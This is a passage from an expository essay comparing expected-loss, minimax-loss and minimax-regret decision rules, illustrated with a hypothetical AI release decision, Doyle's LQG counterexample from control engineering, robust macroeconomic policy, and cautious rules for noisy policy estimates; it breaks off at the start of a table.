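# When safety-critical AI decisions should prefer bounded-error heuristics to optimal model-based rules

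## Two kinds of decision rule and three ways to judge them

A decision rule is a fixed way of turning evidence into an action. A central bank's formula for setting interest rates is one, and so is the checklist that an artificial intelligence (AI) company works through before it releases a system. For some decision rules, the designer writes down assumptions about how the world works and derives the rule that would do best if they held. Others are cruder but have a limit on how badly they can do across a stated range of possibilities. Engineers, central bankers, investors, bank regulators and aviation authorities have had to choose between the two kinds. The people who oversee AI systems and decide on their release now face the same choice.

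Decision rules can be judged by more than one standard. Statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald set out in 1950, starts from a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world, and a loss for each combination of the two. If one action has the smallest loss in every state, it is the best choice. Usually no action does, so the theory offers several criteria for choosing, which can favor different actions even when the losses are the same.

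### One release decision, three answers

Suppose a developer has trained an AI model and does not know whether it is safe or dangerous. The developer can release the model freely, release it with safeguards such as limits on who may use it, or withhold it. Free release causes no loss if the model is safe and a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, if it is dangerous. Release with safeguards causes a loss of 2 if the model is safe and 10 if it is dangerous. Withholding the model causes a loss of 6 in either case because its benefits are forgone.

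| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss at a 1% chance of danger | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 94 |
| Release with safeguards | 2 | 10 | 2.08 | 10 | 4 |
| Withholding | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6 | 6 |

The most familiar criterion is expected loss, which is the sum of the losses in each state weighted by that state's probability. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 1%, free release has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.00. The expected loss is 2.08 for safeguards and 6 for withholding, so a developer who minimizes expected loss releases freely.

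Under minimax loss, the developer uses no probabilities and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 100, 10 and 6, so the developer withholds the model, which has the worst-case loss of 6.

Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, but it compares actions by their regret, which is an action's loss in a given state minus the loss of the best action in that state. If the model is safe, free release is best, and the regrets of free release, release with safeguards and withholding are 0, 2 and 6. If the model is dangerous, withholding is best, and the regrets are 94, 4 and 0. Minimax regret picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is release with safeguards.

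All three calculations start from the same six losses, so the disagreement is about how to act without knowing the state. The expected-loss answer also depends heavily on *p*, the chance of danger. Free release has an expected loss of 100*p* and safeguards have one of 2 + 8*p*, which are equal when *p* is about 2.2%. Above that point safeguards are better, and above 50% withholding is best. A developer whose best guess is 1%, but who could easily be wrong by a factor of three, can't tell whether free release or safeguards would have the lower expected loss.

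Actual release decisions involve more options. These include gradual release, gated access and hosted access, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The paper lists this variety and uncertainty about later effects among the special difficulties of frontier AI, the most capable current systems.

### What a model assumes and what a bound limits

A developer that releases freely at a 1% chance of danger is following a model-based rule, which is derived by optimising under stated assumptions about how the world works. The 1% might come from a statistical model that turns test results into a probability of danger. If the developer treats that estimate as the true figure, it is using a plug-in rule. If the true chance is 3%, free release has an expected loss of 3.00, compared with 2.24 for safeguards, so the mistake is modest. If the true chance is 10%, the expected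 losses are 10.00 and 2.80, and the mistake is much larger.

The 1% could be wrong because of estimation error or misspecification. Estimation error comes from having too little data to estimate a model's parameters precisely, even if the model's form is right, and further testing reduces it. Misspecification means that the model's form or assumptions are wrong, which more data of the same kind does not fix. If the testers never try the requests that hostile users will make, they learn as little about those users from the ten-thousandth test as from the first. The econometrician Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, makes a closely related distinction between statistical imprecision, which vanishes as a sample grows, and what econometricians call identification problems, which only better data can ease.

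A bounded-error rule keeps its loss or regret within a known limit across a stated uncertainty set, the range of possible states or models over which the designer takes the worst case. For example, if the uncertainty set is "safe" and "dangerous", the rule "Always release with safeguards" never has a loss above 10 or a regret above 4. It is also a simple rule, meaning that it uses few inputs and requires little or no estimation.

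A rule often has one property without the other. "Always release freely" is at least as simple, but the tightest bound on its loss is 100. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) selects a commitment of computing power by minimising worst regret across thirteen sets of assumptions about the technology, with regret measured in percentage points of catastrophe probability. That choice has bounded regret across the thirteen sets, but it is not simple, because finding it takes a calibrated model and a search.

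It also matters what the bound limits. It may limit the loss on a single occasion, as safeguards do by holding the loss to 10 whatever happens. It may limit expected loss, which still allows far larger losses on single occasions. A bound on regret can be small even when the loss is enormous, if every alternative would have been nearly as bad. A bound on the long-run error rate, such as a guarantee that a test will wrongly clear no more than 5% of dangerous models, limits how often errors happen but not how much damage each one does.

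Manski makes this last criticism of medical trials. By convention, researchers fix the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5% and the chance of wrongly rejecting it at 10 to 20%, regardless of how much each error would harm patients. Regret also accounts for the harm. When a rule chooses between two treatments, its regret in a given state is the probability that it errs multiplied by the welfare lost when it does.

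The same multiplication applies to the release example. Suppose the developer freely releases every model that a test clears and withholds the rest. If the test misses 5% of dangerous models, regret in the dangerous state is 0.05 × 94 = 4.7, which is worse than the 4 that safeguards guarantee without a test. The test has to miss fewer than about 4.3% of dangerous models to offer a better bound. Even this comparison makes the test look better than it is, because 4.7 is an average over many uses, and the regret is 94 whenever a dangerous model gets through. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of how economists design research to guide policy, makes the general point that a regret bound of this kind covers the procedure, averaged over the samples it might have drawn, and gives no assurance about the recommendation produced from one actual sample.

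### Expected loss and the missing probability

Expected loss has the strongest theoretical justification of the three criteria. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain consistency axioms acts as though maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, which is equivalent to minimising expected loss. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, conclude from this that any rule which implies no probabilities will, in some circumstances, break an axiom that looks reasonable.

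The axioms ensure that a consistent person has a probability, but not that the probability is any good. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that none of the specific estimates cited in the policy debate is justified. It objects to governments imposing costly restrictions based on such forecasts, but not to companies using them privately. The essay is about the risk of human extinction, which is harder to estimate than the chance that one model will prove harmful, but neither estimate can draw on a long record of similar cases.

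Bayesian statisticians, who express uncertainty as probability, have proposed default distributions for people with no view of their own. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that they have never agreed on one and that the choice affects the decision. The release example supports the second point, since treating the two states as equally likely gives expected losses of 50 for free release and 6 for each of the other options, far from the answer at 1%.

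A defender of expected loss can argue that the developer needs to know only whether the probability exceeds 2.2%, not its exact value. That is a good answer when the evidence clearly puts the probability above or below 2.2%, but not when informed people disagree about which side it falls on.

An intermediate approach still calculates expected losses but does not require a single probability. In the version Anderson and Zachary describe, the planner specifies a set of admissible probabilities and chooses the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. If the developer will commit only to a chance of danger between 0.5% and 5%, the worst expected losses are 5.00 for free release, 2.40 for safeguards and 6.00 for withholding, so the developer chooses safeguards. If the set includes every probability from 0 to 1, the method is the same as minimax loss.

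### The worst case as the only guide

Minimax loss selects withholding the model whether the chance of danger is one in two or one in a billion. The choice is nearly as insensitive to the size of the losses. Withholding would still be selected if its loss were 9.9 instead of 6 and safeguards carried no loss whenever the model is safe.

Minimax loss can also base its recommendation on a state in which the decision hardly matters, a fault that Anderson and Zachary stress. If the table also includes a state in which a rival releases an equally dangerous model anyway, with a loss of 119 under free release and 120 under either alternative, minimax loss then recommends free release. It does so because the loss is one point lower in a catastrophe the developer cannot prevent. Minimax regret still recommends safeguards, since the regrets in the new state are only 0, 1 and 1.

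Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that one can accept the classic axioms for minimax loss, which John Milnor published in 1954, without accepting this. Minimax loss is the only rule that satisfies the axioms if the ranges of outcomes in different states overlap. If some states always have worse outcomes than all the others, as in the case of the rival, a rule that ignores those states also satisfies the axioms.

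For anyone who oversees AI, the most damaging objection may be Savage's old one that minimax loss can make a person act as if they knew nothing, however much evidence they receive. In the release example, suppose a test catches 99.9% of dangerous models. If the developer freely releases the models that pass, the expected loss in the dangerous state is 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 6 = 6.09. This is more than 6, so the developer withholds every model, whatever the test shows. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, reject the criterion for a similar reason. They study a person who does not know how informative her data are. Under a worst-case criterion, she must allow for the possibility that the data are worthless, so her best response is to ignore them.

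The case for minimax loss is strongest when the worst outcome is a catastrophe and nobody can quantify the odds. An article in Lawfare describes a widely held view among scholars of regulation that choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad may then be justified, and presents AI as a prime example. This view applies only if the risk of catastrophe is non-trivial, and judging that requires a rough estimate of its probability. The argument is therefore closer to the halfway position, which uses a set of admissible probabilities, than to pure minimax loss.

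### Regret and the menu

A state in which every option does about equally badly adds almost nothing to regret, so a catastrophe that no option can prevent does not determine the choice under minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary compared minimax regret with minimax loss on random problems with three options and two equally likely states, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax loss and 0.329 under minimax regret. Always choosing the option with the lowest average cost gives 0.325, the best possible result. Minimax regret came within 0.004 of that, but costs drawn this way include no catastrophes.

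Minimax regret has its own weakness, which is that its choice can depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose the developer could also withhold the model and pay for defences against the suspected danger, at a loss of 8 if the danger is imaginary and 1 if it is real. The best achievable loss in the dangerous state falls from 6 to 1, so regrets in that state become 99 for free release, 9 for safeguards and 5 for withholding. Across both states the worst regrets are now 99, 9 and 6, with 8 for the new option. The choice moves from safeguards to withholding, even though the new option is not chosen. Decision theorists call this menu dependence. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff considered it a very serious flaw, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest.

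Menu dependence also leaves the rule open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary proved that if an option has a lower loss than every other option in at least one scenario, adding a new option with suitable losses can make it the minimax-regret choice. For example, an advocate of free release could propose a venture that gains 94 if the model is safe and loses 101 if it is dangerous. The worst regrets would then be 94 for free release, 95 for the venture, 96 for safeguards and 100 for withholding, so the rule would choose free release. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one prevents this manipulation, but some menu dependence remains. Anderson and Zachary showed that, with three or more options, a well-behaved rule based on regrets avoids menu dependence only if it amounts to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities.

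*Econometrics For Decision Making* answers Chernoff by citing the economist Amartya Sen, who held that axioms of this kind cannot by themselves settle whether a criterion is sound. Manski cares about whether menu dependence makes anyone worse off. When minimax regret selects a single option, that option is never dominated, meaning that no other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This answers the charge that minimax regret is irrational better than the charge that it can be manipulated. Manipulation is the main concern for AI because developers draw up their own menus, and the obvious precaution is to fix the list of options before anyone computes a regret.

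The list of states, or scenarios, needs the same care. Anderson and Zachary proved that if a decision has *n* adjustable quantities and the losses are suitably smooth, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax answer, however many the planner has listed. For a single quantity, such as the size of a budget, at most two scenarios determine it. A planner who uses minimax to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore get an answer that depends on a few arbitrarily chosen scenarios.

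*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list even the relevant events for frontier AI. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation, distinguishes this ignorance from Knightian uncertainty, in which people can define the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Minimax criteria are designed for Knightian uncertainty. Under ignorance, a bound still holds over the uncertainty set, but the true state may lie outside that set.

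A newer difficulty, raised by Lim and Park (2026) in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, is that a person who adopts a minimax rule before seeing the data may reasonably want to abandon it afterwards. A minimax rule is typically also the expected-loss rule for one set of probabilities, the least favourable one. In the original release example, suppose the developer can serve three quarters of its users with the safeguarded version and withhold the model from the rest, with losses scaling with those shares. The worst regret falls from 4 to 3, the lowest that any mixture allows. The least favourable probabilities here put the chance of danger at 50%. A developer that believes the chance is nearer 1% will find it hard to stick to the plan once the tests come back clean.

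Guarding against poor data also slows learning, even under minimax regret. In the model of Che and colleagues, the person eventually learns the truth if her source is fixed and at all informative. But her error shrinks exponentially in the square root of the number of observations, whereas it would shrink exponentially in the number itself if she knew the quality of the source.

### Manski's case for minimax regret

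Manski observes that when evidence fits several theories, scientists tend to settle on one, often the simplest, and make exact predictions from it. He calls this habit "incredible certitude". He thinks they should instead report every answer that the data and credible assumptions allow. That range becomes the uncertainty set, and the policymaker chooses by a criterion that works tolerably well across all of it. Manski favours minimax regret because it measures how much can be lost by not knowing the true state of the world. He claims only that the resulting choice is reasonable, because when no option dominates, nobody can show that a choice is optimal without pretending to know the true state.

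Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, show how wide the range of values consistent with the data can be. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without any assumption about the nonrespondents, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. The width of that interval is the share of people who did not respond, so it would be just as wide for a poll ten times the size with the same response rate. Using 54.4% as the estimate of his support requires assuming that nonrespondents have the same preferences as respondents.

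In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski reworks a study of juvenile sentencing in Utah to show how such a range can lead to a decision. Judges had confined 11% of young male offenders, and 23% of those committed no new offence within two years. Of the 89% whom judges did not confine, 41% committed no new offence. A plug-in rule would confine nobody, because 41% is higher than 23%. But judges do not sentence at random, and nobody observed how the unconfined would have fared in confinement. Allowing for every possible unobserved outcome, confining everyone would succeed with between 2.5% and 91.5% of offenders, and confining no one with between 36.5% and 47.5%. The worst regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one, so minimax regret selects confining everyone. Minimax loss depends only on the lower ends of the ranges, so it selects confining no one.

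This result shows that minimax regret is not necessarily a cautious rule. It selected the policy whose outcomes the data left most uncertain, because a wide range has a high upper end as well as a low lower end. With two options whose ranges are independent, the criterion selects the one with the better midpoint. In the earlier example, it favoured safeguards over free release because the possible loss was as large as 100. It would have been much more favourable to an untried option with a smaller possible loss. If the authorities in Utah could confine 55% of offenders and not the other 45%, the worst regret would fall to about 0.25. Manski recommends such diversification where it is feasible, though rules requiring equal treatment of equals often forbid it.

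Dominitz and Manski see no sign that advanced AI will predict the missing outcomes and shrink the uncertainty set to a point. The machine-learning methods they found in published work mostly fill gaps with constructed values, assuming that data go missing at random. Adding variables does not make that assumption true. They expect systems of the current design to do no better than people at finding credible assumptions, and they worry that users will trust the output too much. They also concede that they cannot see proprietary research, and that AI may one day find an approach to uncertainty that no human can now imagine.

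Their logical point applies to any predictor, however capable. If the same data fit several states, only a different kind of data or a further assumption can tell the states apart. The forecast about AI has weaker support, because it comes from a reading of published techniques and not from a trial of machines against people. An AI system that can propose new measurements, or defend an assumption from detailed knowledge of a case, need not rely on those techniques. Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence in a decision maker is the ability to specify a realistic set of states, one that uses all the credible information without assuming what nobody knows. By that standard, an AI system that reported a 1% chance of danger would also have to show which states it had ruled out, and on what evidence.

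## The optimal controller that has no safety margin

In control engineering, a rule and its assumptions fit into a few equations, so engineers can calculate what happens when one assumption is slightly wrong. By the early 1970s, theorists could derive the best possible controller for a machine from a model of it. In 1978 John Doyle showed that this controller can fail when the machine differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount.

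### Feedback and stability margins

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A car's cruise control, for example, opens the throttle when the car falls below the set speed. Engineers call the controlled system the plant. Each correction changes the next measurement, so the plant and the controller form a loop. The loop is stable if disturbances die away and unstable if they grow, as when a driver in a skid steers too hard one way and then even harder the other.

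The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response to a command can differ from the modeled response before the loop becomes unstable. With a gain margin of 0.5 to 2, the loop stays stable if every command has between half and twice its assumed effect. The phase margin is the extra lag that would make the loop unstable, measured in degrees of a 360-degree cycle at the frequency where a signal travels once round the loop and returns at its original size. Lag matters because a correction that arrives late in an oscillation can add to the error. MIT's lecture notes *Robustness to Modeling Errors* present the phase margin as a measure of robustness to errors in the model. Both margins are bounds over an uncertainty set, but they guarantee only stability, and a stable loop can still perform badly.

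### Two optimal controllers

The state of a plant is the list of numbers that, together with future commands and disturbances, determines what the plant does next. An aircraft's state might include its roll angle and roll rate. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the optimal controller for a linear plant when sensors measure its whole state exactly. It minimizes a quadratic cost, which adds squared deviations from the target to squared control effort. The optimal command is a weighted sum of the state variables, with fixed weights.

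Sensors usually measure only part of the state, and they add noise. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller (LQG) therefore includes a Kalman filter, which estimates the full state by running the model alongside the plant and correcting the estimate whenever a measurement differs from the prediction. The controller applies the LQR weights to this estimate. If the model is right and the noise follows a bell curve of known size, no controller with the same measurements has a lower expected cost. LQG is a plug-in rule, so it makes no allowance for errors in the model.

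The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is optimal and has guaranteed safety margins. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount how P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that every LQR loop stays stable if the effect of its commands falls by up to half or rises by any amount. A year later, Safonov and Michael Athans proved that it also has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. These proofs assume that the controller acts continuously. Digital controllers act at intervals, so their guaranteed margins are smaller.

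Engineers still value LQR's guaranteed margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares LQR with backstepping for suppressing an aircraft's rolling oscillation. The two methods have equally large margins in the flight condition it examines. But a production design must cover many conditions, and only LQR's margins are guaranteed at all of them.

LQG did less well in its first realistic trials. Safonov and Fan report that in simulations of a Trident submarine, an LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theoretical design. The cause, which nobody had yet identified, was inadequate attention to stability margins.

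### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's plant has two state variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The controller issues a command *u* and receives a measurement *y*:

- rate of change of *x*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*
- rate of change of *x*₂ = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*
- *y* = *x*₁ + *v*

Here *w* is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and *v* is measurement noise of intensity 1. Without control, any error grows exponentially. The optimal controller minimizes the long-run average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², where a larger *q* puts more weight on deviations relative to control effort.

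If the full state is available, the optimal command is *u* = −*f*(*x*₁ + *x*₂), where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The optimal Kalman filter corrects each estimated state variable at a rate of *k* times the gap between the measured and predicted *y*, where *k* = 2 + √(4 + σ). The LQG controller uses the same formula for *u*, with the filter's estimates in place of *x*₁ and *x*₂.

Suppose each command has *m* times its assumed effect, while the controller's internal model has *m* = 1. Stability requires, among other conditions, that 1 + (1 − *m*)*fk* be positive, so *m* must be less than 1 + 1/(*fk*). When *q* and σ are both 1, *f* and *k* are both about 4.24, and the limit is 1.056. A plant that responds 6% more strongly than the model is therefore unstable under the optimal controller.

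Raising *q* or σ increases *f* or *k* and brings the limit closer to 1. With *q* at 1 and σ at a trillion, the limit is about 1.0000002. The designer can make *q* or σ as large as they like, so no gain margin, however small, covers every LQG design. Lowering *q* and σ hardly helps, because *f* and *k* never fall below 4 and the controller therefore never tolerates an excess of more than 1/16.

On the same plant, LQR is stable whenever *mf* is greater than 2. With *q* at 1, this means it is stable for any *m* above 0.47. Both controllers use the same optimal weights, so adding the filter causes the loss of margin.

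The noise model helps to explain why. In Doyle's equations a steady disturbance *w* has no lasting effect on *x*₁, because its effects through the two state variables cancel. The designer of the optimal filter therefore makes little allowance for a lasting push from outside. An error in the gain creates such a push by adding an unmodelled (*m* − 1)*u* through the control input.

### A simple controller on the same plant

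The control engineer Sigurd Skogestad later recomputed the margins for Doyle's plant and compared several controllers, setting *q* to 1 for the optimal ones. One was a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard simple controller in industry. Its command combines terms for the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The controller does not estimate the state.

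| Controller | Lowest gain factor | Highest gain factor | Phase margin | Tolerable extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| LQR | 0.47 | no limit | 62° | 0.27 s |
| PID | 0.33 | no limit | 46° | 0.08 s |
| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° | 0.25 s |
| LQG, noise at the input only, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 | 61° | 0.27 s |

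The PID controller tolerates any gain factor above about 0.33, although Skogestad tuned it with a formula that ignores the plant's instability. This does not make PID a bounded-error rule, because he calculated the margins of one tuning on one plant, and no theorem guarantees such margins for PID controllers in general.

The PID controller also tolerates less delay than Doyle's LQG design because it reacts much faster. At Skogestad's settings, it amplifies rapid measurement noise about 1,000 times in its command. Doyle's idealised noise is equally strong at every frequency, so the quantity that LQG minimises is infinite for this controller. A practical version would need more filtering, which would limit its gain margin.

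Delay matters for LQR too. A controller can tolerate large errors of one kind but almost none of another. With *q* raised to a million, LQR has a phase margin of 70 degrees, but an extra delay of 0.0016 seconds makes it unstable.

### Optimisation or assumptions

The last three rows of the table come from the same optimisation with different assumptions about noise. Skogestad let the disturbance enter only at the same point as the command. This made little difference by itself, but when he also raised σ enormously, the LQR margins returned almost in full. This is a form of loop transfer recovery, which *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) describes as a technique engineers developed after Doyle's result to restore the lost margins. The technique doesn't work on every plant, and under Doyle's original noise structure no value of σ recovers the margins.

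The engineer deliberately exaggerates the disturbance intensity, here to a trillion, to get a filter that relies less on the model, then checks whether the margins are acceptable. The optimisation still computes the filter, but the noise assumptions are now tuning parameters and no longer describe the plant.

Dropping the model does not solve the problem. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) applied reinforcement learning to a digital version of Doyle's example. In this method, a program improves a controller by trying variations and keeping those that lower the cost. The resulting controller had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and tolerated gain factors only from 0.963 to 1.011, compared with 0.980 to 1.0007 for the optimal LQG design. They recovered larger margins by adding random perturbations to the commands during training, and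 the loss in performance depended on the size of the perturbations.

In these results, the lack of margin comes mostly from how the problem was stated. Neither the LQG cost nor the first training run included any chance that the gain was wrong, so neither rewarded tolerating that error. Optimisation also contributes, because it will give up any amount of margin for a small reduction in expected cost unless the designer penalises the loss of margin.

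Doyle's example shows that LQG has no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that most LQG designs are fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that when the model error is small enough, the extra cost of a plug-in LQG controller is at most proportional to the square of the error. Halving the error therefore cuts the bound on the extra cost to a quarter. The size of error allowed depends on the plant, and in Doyle's example it is tiny. Skogestad observes that LQG, repackaged as model predictive control, is now used almost everywhere with little mention of Doyle's problem, and he wonders whether sensible design choices usually avoid it. Doyle concluded that LQG designers must test the margins of each design.

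### Designing for the worst member of a set

Robust control makes that test part of the design. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set of possible plants and looks for the controller with the best worst-case performance across the set. This is the minimax loss criterion, with the plant as the unknown state.

Suppose an error doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it. The controller applies a correction of *c* times the error, and the plant multiplies that correction by an uncertain factor *m*. After one step, the remaining error is 2 − *mc* times the old one. If *m* is exactly 1, choosing *c* = 2 removes the error in one step. But if *m* turns out to be 2, the same choice makes the error change sign and still double at every step.

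| Uncertainty set for *m* | Best correction *c* | Error left after one step if *m* = 1 | Worst error left after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 to 1.5 | 1.67 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 to 2 | 1.43 | 57% | 86% |
| 0.8 to 3 | 1.05 | 95% | 116% |

Widening the set slows correction when the model is right. In the last row the worst error grows even under the best correction, so no fixed value of *c* can guarantee stability. The engineer must then narrow the set by measuring *m* better, or build a different kind of controller.

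The shape of the set matters as well as its width. According to Safonov and Fan, engineers in the 1970s commonly designed multi-loop feedback systems one loop at a time. In 1979 Doyle gave an example showing the danger of checking margins one loop at a time, since gains can be wrong in several loops at once.

### A penalty on departures from the model

Economists had built their theories on the older version of control theory, which assumes a correct model, just as engineers were losing confidence in it. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, imported the engineers' remedy. They start from a single reference model and imagine an opponent who distorts it to hurt the policymaker. The opponent pays a penalty for each distortion, so the policymaker chooses the rule that minimises the largest value of

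expected loss − θ × relative entropy.

Relative entropy measures how far the distorted model is from the reference model. It is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the data, averaged under the distorted model, so it is small when data would barely help to tell the models apart. If θ is infinite, the opponent cannot distort the model at all and the result is the ordinary optimal rule, while a lower θ gives more protection.

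Under any distorted model, the expected loss is at most the penalised worst-case value plus θ times the distorted model's entropy relative to the original model, so the bound loosens as the two models diverge. Lowering θ raises the penalised worst-case value but makes the bound loosen more slowly. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) says that preferences of this form are used throughout macroeconomics and finance.

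Hansen and Sargent tried the method on Laurence Ball's small model of monetary policy. They derived three interest-rate rules with different values of θ and calculated how each performed as the true economy moved away from the model. The ordinary optimal rule was best when the model was right, but the robust rules did better than it as the distortion grew. The robust rules also changed interest rates more aggressively, because the worst distortions made shocks last longer. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) shows that robustness calls for a stronger response only in some models and can call for a weaker one in others.

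### The set is also an assumption

Critics object that the designer has swapped one assumption for another. Barlevy illustrates this with a hiker lost in a forest who knows that a straight road passes exactly one mile away, but not in which direction. Walking a mile out and then around the circle of that radius guarantees reaching the road within 7.28 miles, and the best route guarantees it within about 6.40. The known distance to the road fixes the hiker's uncertainty set, but in economics nothing comparable fixes the reference model or how far from it the set should extend.

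Hansen and Sargent reply that data can help decide how large the set should be. Their test is how often a statistician would choose wrongly between the reference model and the worst-case model. For the milder of their two robust rules, a statistician with 147 observations would choose wrongly 25% of the time, so they consider it reasonable to want protection against that worst case. The same test applies to the 2.2% threshold in the release example. Even with records of 500 comparable releases, a developer choosing between 1% and 2.2% would pick the wrong figure about one time in seven.

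Hansen and Sargent acknowledge a limit to this reply. Some errors are undetectable even with infinite data, because they concern events that never happen under current policy. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports a case from the standard model of monetary policy. In that model, a central bank is supposed to control inflation by how it would respond to departures that do not occur in equilibrium, so no one can learn that response from the record.

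Sims made a more damaging criticism in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). He argued that studies of robust monetary policy varied the coefficients of convenient models while assuming away larger uncertainties. They all ignored that interest rates cannot fall far below zero, and so missed the danger of a deflationary spiral that a central bank cannot stop. The Federal Reserve's policy rate reached that floor in December 2008. Calling a policy "robust" may discourage people from looking for dangers outside the set of models considered.

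Engineers can make the same mistake with a list of scenarios. Skogestad (2023) warns in *Deleted MPC details* that designing for a few chosen plants is generally optimistic, because the worst case may fall between them, for example at a time delay between two of the listed values.

The best defence of robust control is that the ordinary optimal rule also rests on an uncertainty set, one with a single member. Any wider set that includes the reference model allows for more possibilities, provided that the designer can accept the loss of performance. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) extends the approach to several models, each of which the decision maker treats as a simplification. These arguments justify stating a set, but they don't address Sims's complaint about what economists had left out.

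### Testing a decision against its model

Sims wanted to keep worst-case calculations to help people assess uncertainty, but not to replace that assessment. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) develops tests of this kind for decisions that minimise expected loss.

One test measures how much of an action's expected loss comes from its worst few per cent of outcomes. Another finds the worst probability distribution for each action within a given relative entropy of the model, and widens that range until a different action becomes best. The worst distribution is the model's probability of each state multiplied by e^(λ × loss) and rescaled to sum to 1, so the most harmful states gain the most weight. In the release example, the best action changes from free release to safeguards at a relative entropy of only 0.005.

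A third test reweights the model's outcomes at random many times and counts how often each action comes out best. The tests can disagree, as they did in a fictitious choice between funding a vaccine and continuing to treat patients as they fall ill. Treatment had a slightly lower expected loss but a wider spread of outcomes, so a tiny worst-case distortion made vaccination look better. Under random reweighting, which can shift weight toward good outcomes as well as bad ones, vaccination did not come out best more often than treatment. Someone who fears that the model understates bad outcomes has reason to follow the worst-case test, while someone with no view about the direction of the error has more reason to follow random reweighting.

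Watson and Holmes leave open how far from the model to search. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) points out that, with a large data set, using a fixed distance makes the decision look robust even if the model is badly wrong. This happens because the model's distribution becomes very concentrated, and so do all the distributions near it.

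A decision that changes easily is not always a cause for concern. When Watson and Holmes tested schedules for breast-cancer screening, the best one began at age 59 and repeated every 15 months, but small changes to the model made another schedule best. The schedules had such similar expected losses that choosing the wrong one would have added little to the loss. Free release is different, because if the chance of danger is well above the estimate, keeping to it leads to a much greater loss than safeguards would.

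## Setting policy from noisy estimates of its effects

Doyle's controller fails when the plant responds slightly more strongly than the model assumes. Economic policymakers know from the start that they have only a rough estimate of how the economy will respond. A central bank might estimate that raising its interest rate by one percentage point lowers inflation by half a point, with a standard error nearly as large as the estimate. Economists often work out the best policy as though such estimates were exact. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) compares this plug-in rule with leaving policy unchanged and with a damped version, which the paper calls the cautious rule.

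### One target and one instrument

Suppose a policymaker wants to move an outcome by *y*. An action of size *a* moves it by θ*a*, where θ is the true effect of one unit of action, and the loss is the squared error, (*y* − θ*a*)². If she knew θ, she could hit the target by choosing *a* = *y*/θ. But she has only an estimate *X*, which follows a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ².

The plug-in action is *y*/*X*, which becomes huge when the estimated effect *X* is near zero. If *y*, σ and θ all equal 1, the estimate has about a 5% chance of falling within 0.1 of zero, where the loss is at least 81. It has about a 0.5% chance of falling within 0.01 of zero, where the loss is at least 9,801. Each time the band around zero narrows tenfold, the probability falls tenfold but the smallest loss in the band rises about a hundredfold, so the contributions to expected loss grow without limit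 and the expected loss is infinite. This holds for any nonzero effect and any standard error, however small.

To derive the cautious rule, suppose the policymaker had no view about θ before she saw the estimate. Afterwards she regards θ as normally distributed around *X* with variance σ², and the expected loss of an action is

(*y* − *Xa*)² + σ²*a*².

The first term is the square of the average miss, and the second is the variance that the action adds. The sum is smallest at *a* = *yX*/(*X*² + σ²), which is the plug-in action multiplied by *X*²/(*X*² + σ²). This factor is 1/2 when the estimate equals its standard error and 9/10 when the estimate is three times its standard error. Because *X*² + σ² is never less than 2σ|*X*|, the cautious action never exceeds |*y*|/(2σ) in size.

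The table shows losses for single estimates, with *y* and σ both equal to 1.

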